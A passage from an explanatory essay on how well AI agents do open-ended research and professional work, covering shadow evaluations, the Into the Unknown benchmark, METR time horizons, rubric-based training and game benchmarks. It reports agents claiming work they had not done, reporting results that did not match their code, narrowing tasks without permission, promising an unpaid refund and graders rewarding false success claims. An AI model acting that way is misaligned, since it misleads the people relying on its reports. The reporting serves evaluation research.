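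Each agent combined Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had $3,000 of model credits, time on graphics processors, its own computer and full access to the web. It could send drafts to a second copy of the model that acted as a referee, and to three outside AI reviewing tools. The deadline was five days, but both agents submitted drafts that their own referee rated a "weak reject", so the researchers gave them a sixth day. The researchers also fixed a fault in the scaffold and asked for a clearer rewrite. The people who wrote the original papers then scored the results as they would a conference submission.

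| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, thought its main measurement might be circular. For instance, the agent had trained a model on cheerful text and then measured cheerfulness by counting cheerful words.

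The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing, although nine of the 11 coauthors who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also started in roughly the right place, since both graders said the initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The Personas agent found that training a model to sound misaligned did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that interested Africa.

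### Where the projects went wrong

The Personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods. After one method gave encouraging early results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Kirgis and colleagues count this as poor judgement about what publishable research requires. Both agents also relied heavily on small or artificial datasets, which the graders considered a serious flaw.

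The TabPFN agent gave up on its ideas too quickly. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, and never tried another, although it had more than 100 hours left. It changed the goal and argued that no such detector could exist. It could have started a fresh copy of itself that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used this option. Kirgis and colleagues call this ineffective backtracking. They acknowledge that the task required the agent to submit a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result.

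Criticism did not fix either project. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". The AI reviews contained many of the objections that Nguyen later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It needed to redesign the experiments, but it usually added a caveat or narrowed a claim instead. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a lack of creative problem-solving. Africa noticed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

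Neither agent was short of resources. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models learn how long work takes from human writing, and don't account for being able to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

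The agents also lost track of their instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. One agent never used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

### How much two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that succeeded on 30% of such projects would still fail twice in a row 49% of the time. Before the experiments, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept, and their median was also 30%. The logs are more informative than the scores, because similar mistakes appeared in both projects and in two earlier pilot runs.

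The graders may have been biased, but bias can't explain much of the result. They were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. In a comment not meant for the formal review, Africa complained that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". But the agents' own referee, which saw only the finished paper and a review form, found many of the same flaws and never recommended acceptance.

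The researchers' opinions may have affected how they read the logs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for arguing that runaway progress from self-improving AI is unlikely soon. They recruited coauthors who don't all share this view, and those coauthors interpret the failures differently.

Cong Lu, who helped create an earlier automated researcher called The AI Scientist, thinks a more restrictive scaffold would easily have prevented some of the failures, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a translation of a Nature news story. The fault in OpenClaw did force 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time.

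To check this, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from Nguyen for this attempt. The result makes it unlikely that a fault specific to OpenClaw explains the earlier failure, but it doesn't test Lu's proposal, because Codex is also a general-purpose scaffold.

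General-purpose scaffolds can support long projects when the goal is clear. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an experiment in which members of the same team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent, the older Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, succeeded. Success at this task was easy to confirm, whereas the research agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a convincing answer.

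Developers have since released better models than those tested in the shadow evaluations. The team could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. The team planned more shadow evaluations with newer models, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

### Follow-ups to fifteen scientific papers

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested some of those newer models on a larger set of questions. Ten scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and chemistry, and specified what a good follow-up must achieve. Lee and colleagues told the agents these conditions in advance and turned them into a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading work that has no single correct answer.

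The scientists chose the direction, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can choose one. But for about half the questions, the agents had to work out which experiment would give an answer. One question was how much noise in a quantum computer a particular method can tolerate before its output fails.

Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed a separate integrity check, mostly because the agent claimed work it had not done or reported results that did not match its code or records. The table covers the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

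| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Share of the scientists' criteria met | Papers that met at least 90% of the success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 84% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 80% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 75% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 67% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 60% | 0 |

The total of zero makes the agents look worse than they were. A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, and 128 of the 135 had inadequate files or records, for example because the agent failed to save a plan before running its evaluation. No human scientists took the same test, so we don't know how many good papers would pass. But 83 papers also missed a scientific target, which better record-keeping would not have fixed.

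GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, including its own. As a check, the scientists reviewed papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which model had written each one. Astra's assessments agreed with all 41 criticisms the scientists made about whether the papers had achieved their goals. This supports the low scores, but the check didn't cover Astra's own papers, and comparing criticisms would not show whether Astra graded too harshly.

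In *Into the Unknown*, nine of Opus 4.8's 15 papers claimed work the model had not done. This seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, in which Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the same model to misrepresent its results. Supervision may explain some of the difference. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was instructed to double-check its helpers and caught five false or invented results before they reached the paper. Newer models may also need less supervision, since only one of Astra's papers made such a claim.

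Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but accidentally left four out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything was finished, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 experimental runs were complete, and Fable relied on that report in later reviews. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent identified a requirement it had missed but accepted a weaker result or only documented the problem. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

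### Mistaking noise for progress

An agent can't decide sensibly when to stop if it misreads its own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this from an agent's log without knowing the right answer. A language model identifies the agent's statements, such as predictions and beliefs, and its actions, such as running an experiment, and quotes the log for each one. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the log. The method then links each statement to the actions that tested it. Only the result of an action can support or refute a statement, so an agent gains nothing by writing confidently about work it never did.

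Most of the scores are the number of times the agent did what good research requires, divided by the number of times it had the chance. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments but read and judged the results of only 30, so it scored 30/62, or 0.48, on that measure.

Shi and colleagues applied the method to 119 existing runs. Agents trained a small language model in 91 of them, designed computer hardware in 20, and tried to beat a speed record for training a model in eight. The hardware and speed-record logs included the true result of many experiments, so the researchers could check the agents' conclusions. The table shows how often an experiment really beat the best result so far in its run.

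| The agent's conclusion | Speed record (310 experiments) | Hardware design (150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| It was an improvement | 16% | 29% |
| It was not an improvement | 1% | 20% |
| None stated | 3% | 31% |

In the speed-record runs, the agents' conclusions were informative but far too optimistic. Repeating an identical experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, so many apparent gains were noise. Of the 324 experiments that built on an earlier one, 194 built on a gain that wasn't real. In the hardware runs, a design was no more likely to have improved when the agent claimed it had than when the agent made no such claim. Some of these errors may come from a strict definition of improvement, since an agent might call a design improved because it beat the previous version rather than the best one. Even so, the results agree with *TasteVal*, in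 which Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for noise.

The most successful runs kept trying new ideas. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tested more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. The number of steps a run took had almost no relation to its success. In hardware design, the fourth and later attempts at an idea used 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gains. These results don't prove that late exploration causes success, because a better model might both explore more and achieve more. When the same model attempted a task twice, the better run had more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. The agents had time to explore, as half of the hardware runs stopped before using a fifth of their time.

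### Papers that passed peer review

A few AI-written papers have satisfied expert reviewers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that the creators of The AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means a weak accept, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the creators had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) dates the workshop to 2025 and calls this the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal peer review.

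However, peer review involves a lot of luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The AI Scientist's creators avoided this problem by disclosing all three submissions, but only one was accepted, at a workshop that welcomed negative results.

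Papers at the main conferences had more human help. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2025 paper by the system Zochi, but people helped to review and prepare the paper and to defend it against the reviewers' criticisms. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted for a main talk. Researchers used an AI system to automate parts of that project, then thoroughly checked and edited the manuscript. People may have supplied the judgement missing from the shadow evaluations by deciding which results to trust and when each paper was ready.

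Claims that agents now match leading researchers without such help rely on AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that its system's papers scored higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. One of its two AI reviewers was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that Africa and Nguyen rejected. But in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* by Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), three other AI models reviewed papers from several automated systems, and even the best system averaged less than 2.5 out of 5.

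*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) went further by having agents choose their own questions. Two AI models reviewed the five resulting papers and rated them high for correctness but lower for novelty, and neither clearly recommended any paper for a main conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. An agent that asks such questions can finish a sound project without having to change direction, but the result adds little to what people already know.

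### Judgement, feedback or a sense of time

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on an early belief and could not use later evidence.

A poor sense of time is unlikely to be the main cause. Opus 4.8 spent too little time and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too much, but their papers had similar flaws. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents had no deadline, and the scaffold restarted them up to five times unless they judged their work complete. Longer runs by the same agent did not score noticeably better.

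How badly the agents used feedback depended on the kind of feedback. With the automatic score in *TasteVal*, models could improve through small changes. When a referee says that the whole premise is wrong, small changes can't fix the problem, but the agents in the shadow evaluations kept making them.

Some of this was due to a lack of judgement, as the agents didn't recognise that the fatal objections in the AI reviews mattered more than the others. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in *Into the Unknown* even when it recognised the problem. It was trying to improve a method for simulating materials, and after many attempts it acknowledged that its version had missed a main target and did worse on all three new materials. It then wrote the paper instead of looking for another method. It may have run out of ideas, or it may have treated an honest account of failure as an acceptable place to stop.

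Researchers could tell these explanations apart by running several copies of the TabPFN agent from the point where it had rejected its sixth approach. They could tell one copy which criticisms were fatal, order another to start again without giving a reason, and remind a third how much time it had left. If the copy that was told the fatal criticisms then produced a good paper, the agent had lacked judgement about what mattered. If the copy that was ordered to start again did just as well, the agent had been stuck on its early conclusions. A person could provide either kind of help in a few minutes. If nothing helped, the agent probably lacked better ideas, and a person would have to contribute much more of the research.

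## What lies outside the training domain, and whether judgement can be trained

An agent that runs out of ideas halfway through a project may be facing work its training did not prepare it for. Its developer can try to extend the training, so the next model might not have the same weakness. Whether this works depends on what was new about the project and whether anyone can reward a model for handling it well.

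### Four ways for work to be new

In statistics, a case is out of distribution when it comes from a different probability distribution than the training examples did. The idea is easy to apply to a program that learned to recognise cats from daylight photographs and now has to recognise them at night, but much harder to apply to a language model trained on most of the public internet. Nearly every request differs from everything in the training text, if only in wording, but also resembles thousands of passages in it. Outsiders can't inspect the data, and Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that the boundaries of the training distribution have become harder to understand as companies put billions of dollars' worth of data into their models.

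To test fairly whether models fail out of distribution, researchers have to specify in advance what is new about the task. If they call a task out of distribution only because the model failed at it, the claim that models fail out of distribution becomes true by definition.

A model that advises a bicycle shop could face four kinds of novelty. Last month's sales figures are new content because they aren't in the training text, but the arithmetic is the same as for any other shop. If the shop starts selling insurance to cyclists, the model faces a new combination, because many people have written about bicycle shops and about insurance but few about both together. A city tax based on the weight of each bicycle would be a new rule, and a method the model learned from other taxes would give the wrong answer. The owner might also decide to keep every employee even if that reduces profit. This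 new standard of success would change the best plan without changing any fact about the shop.

Models can often handle new content with a method they already have, although they can fail even at this, as the kiwis in Apple's word problems show. A new rule is easier to miss because the question still looks familiar. A new standard changes *u* in the formula for expected payoff, so no amount of data about bicycle shops would reveal it. The owner has to mention it or the model has to infer it.

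François Chollet of the ARC Prize Foundation proposed a measure that doesn't need a sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on a task is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised, priors are the knowledge built into it, and experience is the practice it needed. If one player reaches a given standard at a new game after 20 attempts and another needs 20 million, they have the same skill, but the first is far more intelligent in this sense. Chollet's point was that a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough training data, so skill alone reveals little. His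 measure is hard to apply to commercial models because nobody outside the companies can count their experience.

### How an automatic check trains a model

Much of the practice that today's models get comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer starts with a problem that a program can mark, such as broken software that comes with a test. The model writes several attempts, which differ because the software picks each next word partly at random. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward *r* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a common version of the method, the next step is to compare each reward with the group's average:

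*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a value of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The optimising program then adjusts the weights to make the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these values. The cycle repeats a vast number of times with other problems.

Nobody has to show the model a solution, so it can discover methods that its developers don't know. But it has to succeed sometimes, because if all eight attempts fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight.

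The method also strengthens every step in a successful attempt, including the useless ones, and only repetition separates the useful steps from the rest. Repetition is easy when a test takes seconds but impossible for Karpathy's shop, which is the practical reason the method suits checkable tasks. The model also learns to satisfy the check, whether or not the check captures everything the developer wanted.

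### New answers to stated problems

In 2026, AI results in mathematics made it possible to separate novelty from checkability. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős believed that among *n* points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

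By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian determinant of a set of polynomial formulas is the same non-zero number everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can undo the first. To check a counterexample, a reader confirms that the determinant meets this condition and that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this check is very quick, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

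The third result concerns 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and computer scientists had based many other results on the assumption that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that lowers it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

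As with the Millennium Prize problem, the answers were new, but people had stated the problems long before and experts could agree on whether an answer was right. The final check didn't have to be automatic, since nine people had to read the Erdős proof. The rules of logic and the standard of success were also the usual ones. In the bicycle shop's terms, the models handled new content and new combinations. The results are weaker evidence about new rules and almost none about new standards.

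OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems with definite answers. But a clear score doesn't guarantee similar success in other fields. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or designing a model. Each task comes with a working solution, and the agent's result is how much of the gap between that solution's score and the best possible score it closes on a hidden test. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about the first stage of a model's training.

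The best possible score is often perfect, such as 100% accuracy, which may be unattainable, so these figures don't measure how far the models are behind people. They do show that an agent with a measurable goal can still miss most of the possible improvement.

### What else makes a task hard

The evaluator METR summarises agents' abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR pays skilled contractors to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

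*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

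In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) warned that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

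Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because somebody has to pay people to do them. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. The results had also become more sensitive to how they were analysed. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

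Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks, without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the systems. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

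Task length also leaves much of a model's success or failure unexplained. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Tasks of similar length evidently differ in some other way that affects whether the model succeeds.

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's tasks tried to find out what besides length makes a task harder for models. For each task, the researcher compared the average success rate of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with the rate that the curve predicted. If the curve predicts 60% and the models succeed 30% of the time, something other than length has made the task harder. GPT-5.4 then explored each task and answered about 25 questions, most of them yes-or-no, including whether an agent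 could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled the models' training, and whether it required a new idea.

Almost none of the features predicted failure. The three the researcher chose in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to what was expected. The only feature with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether known approaches were enough to solve the task. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of three statistical measures, which could easily happen by chance among so many comparisons.

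This result is surprising if you think checkability explains what AI can do, but it doesn't refute the idea. All the tasks in METR's collection have clear criteria that a program can score, so the analysis couldn't compare them with tasks without such criteria. Similarly, nearly everyone in a professional basketball league is tall, so height is a poor guide to who scores most. GPT-5.4 may also have labelled some tasks wrongly. The researcher still believes that models do best on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a solution step by step, but this belief comes mostly from reading records of the runs.

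METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was assessed as a whole instead of by an automatic score. MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, is at the other extreme. It gives agents precise specifications for real programs, which they rebuild from scratch and may work on for weeks. The best model had scored 56% by July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on METR's other tasks because of the precise specifications, because companies already train models on similar tasks, or both. These explanations are hard to separate, because a precise specification also makes a task easier to train on.

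### Learning a game by playing it

People often start unfamiliar work badly and improve with practice. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether agents do the same by having them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours per game. The agents get the rulebook but have to discover the objectives, of which a player can achieve up to 21. The model's weights stay fixed during play, so it can learn only by writing notes and by summarising its record when that grows too long.

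In July, Epoch AI reported that 30 games of practice had not yet improved the play of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all remained far below an expert who had achieved 20 objectives. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to damage, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 and random play lost 3.5. The agents also tried few of the possible decks, although most of their games didn't count towards the score, which left them free to experiment. With a written strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

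Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human tester had found the same trick, but earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential. Epoch AI then banned the card to test a wider range of skills. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but finding the trick was arguably better exploration than anything the agents had done in July.

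Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, as of early December, the leading models averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best. Only 13 people's scores counted in the comparison. These people came from the designers' networks and had very different amounts of experience with the game.

A model can score high without learning from practice, because a better model may start at a higher level. Epoch AI therefore takes a model's score after eight practice games and subtracts the same model's score when it gets only two games. Each score is the better of two final games. The difference was zero or negative for July's models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three.

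This is real but limited learning. Runs with 18 games instead of ten brought little further benefit, so Epoch AI stopped doing them. In July, an outside auditor found that the agents' notes were full of irrelevant anecdotes and contained contradictions that they hadn't resolved, and argued that the test didn't give the agents a good chance to learn. Epoch AI declined to make the agents reorganise their notes, because it considers good note-taking part of the ability it wants to measure. It has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more from them.

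### Training judgement without an automatic check

A board game still keeps score. To train judgement in work that doesn't, a developer needs a substitute for the score. One possibility is a rubric. A language model reads each attempt, decides which criteria it meets, and adds up their weights:

*r* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ

where *c*ₖ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ₖ is how much that criterion counts. The rest of the training works as before. For advice to the bicycle shop, the criteria might include separating complaints about price from complaints about service, and naming the evidence that would change the recommendation. Whoever writes the rubric has already decided what good advice looks like, so some of the judgement comes from the writer. The model can learn to apply that judgement to many cases the writer never saw.

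Training with rubrics can improve models in fields without a single right answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to answer medical questions. It scored more than a quarter higher on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, than a model trained on a single overall rating of each answer. But a model grades the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so some of the gain could come from learning what such graders score highly.

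AI models used as graders make predictable mistakes. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they favour long, fluent answers and their own writing, and that the order of the answers affects their choice. A customer-service agent might say it has changed a booking when the change failed, and a grader that sees only the conversation may pass the attempt. Quinn and colleagues tested a small model as a grader on customer-service tasks where the true outcome was known. It passed 17.3% of the failed attempts with a general rubric and 11.5% with a rubric derived from attempts with known outcomes. The difference was three attempts, and the new rubric didn't significantly improve the grader's overall agreement with the true results.

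Even a modest grading error rate matters a great deal when success is rare. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task and 50 succeed. A grader that passes every success and 17.3% of the failures will pass 214 attempts, of which only 23% will be real successes. If 500 attempts succeed, that share rises to 85%. Model graders are therefore least reliable on the hardest work, where a training signal would be most valuable.

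If the errors were random, they would mostly slow training, because a real success would still pass more often than a failure. Systematic errors are worse. If the grader always accepts a confident closing message, the model gets a full reward for writing one, whether or not it fixes the booking. Quinn and colleagues did not train a model on their grader's decisions, so their results don't show how quickly a model would learn to do this. A stronger grader would probably make fewer mistakes, but the model in training would also get better at finding those that remain.

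Training on records of past decisions avoids this problem because the rewards come from real outcomes. Pan and colleagues used such records to improve a model's choices in software tasks. Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had already done something similar with published research. They gave a model two ideas for solving the same problem and asked which had performed better in experiments. After training on about 6,000 pairs, their system was right 77% of the time on newer papers, while leading models without the training did no better than chance. On language-processing ideas, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

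Accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI. That is still better than chance, so the system had learned something that carried over to new ideas. But choosing the better of two methods on a fixed benchmark is mainly forecasting. The benchmark already defined what counted as better, and the system didn't have to decide whether the problem was worth solving.

Past decisions also show little about how the options people rejected would have turned out. A business simulation can fill that gap by running the same shop again with different prices, but its rewards reflect only the consequences its designers included. In Vending-Bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund it never paid. Training on the final balance would strengthen that behaviour if the simulated customer never complained or went elsewhere. Such simulations have so far been used mainly as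 tests, so there is little evidence about whether practice in one makes an agent better at running a real firm.

The value of these methods depends on how far the trained judgement transfers. Pan and colleagues trained on software and tested on other software, while the system for comparing research ideas stayed within AI research. Neither experiment shows that good judgement in one profession improves judgement in another. A November study gives some reason for caution, although it changed the agents' scaffolds and not their weights. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports that researchers had language models improve scaffolds for some ARC-AGI-3 games. The scaffolds then did better on those games, but the average gain on other games was only 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 7.4).

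### Training targets that fall, and work that has none

Optimists think each of these weaknesses remains only because no one has yet trained models to overcome it. Epoch AI itself thought in July that companies could probably have improved their models at *Earthborne Rangers* if they had made it a priority. Three months later, the models were learning from practice. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) describes a similar change in another card game. Leading models could barely beat it a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Models also beat ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

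In January, the Georgetown report that Jang discusses gave the more practical example of models struggling to operate a mouse and keyboard. The optimists look right on this point. By September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sceptics reply that these successes come from an unrepresentative sample of work. Games have scores, and a program can check whether an agent has filled in a form correctly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's software tasks as contrived and its group of human testers as small and biased. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that all the tasks in one of its main collections are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires collaboration. It also warned that extending the collection in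 different reasonable ways could produce quite different trends. An agent with a three-year horizon on self-contained tasks might still be unable to do the work of a team.

Jang compares the dispute to a problem in nineteenth-century astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's odd orbit, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Both proposals were reasonable when he made them. The claim that training will also fix the next weakness could likewise prove right or wrong.

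The two sides disagree about how much new training each kind of work will require, which can be measured. If models get better at a new game only after practising on similar ones, a developer will need a separate set of exercises and graders for each profession, and perhaps for each firm. That might be worthwhile for accountancy, where thousands of firms do similar work, but not for one bicycle shop with an unusual owner. If judgement learned in software also improves decisions about hiring or marketing, the developer can avoid most of that expense. A developer could test this by training one copy of a model on software decisions, leaving another copy without that training, and having experienced managers compare the two copies' marketing advice without knowing which was which.

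## How models do on real professional tasks

Several organisations ask experienced people to grade AI models on professional work, and their results seem to disagree. Leading models match experts on one test but fail most of the tasks on another. This is partly because some tests give half credit for a half-finished job and others give none. The tests also differ in how much of the goal the model receives in advance.

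### Tasks with a full brief

In the most fully specified tests, the person who writes the task makes nearly every decision. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) contains 400 tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, which would take a professional 2.7 hours on average. In one published example, an investment firm is considering buying a heating and cooling equipment wholesaler. The prompt gives two possible dates and valuations for a later sale, lists five figures to calculate for each, explains how to divide the profit and specifies the number of decimal places, so the model only has to calculate. Each of the ten grading criteria is a number that the answer must match within a narrow range.

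In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, meeting an average of 67.0% of the criteria. The best score was 77.9% in law but 63.0% in investment banking, even though banking tasks have more exact answers.

Today's models also struggle with longer tasks that have equally clear answers. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 122 public tasks, such as calculating legal fees from billing records or tracing the fault in a payment system. A program compares each result with a hidden reference answer. The program grades a video storyboard partly by how well it follows a reference list of shots, which turns a creative job into a specified task. In late 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reported that the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fully completed 45.9% of tasks, compared with 43.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.6% for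 GPT-6 Astra.

For the five-step argument, these results suggest that a clear check isn't enough to make an agent reliable, at least on long jobs that often require specialist software.

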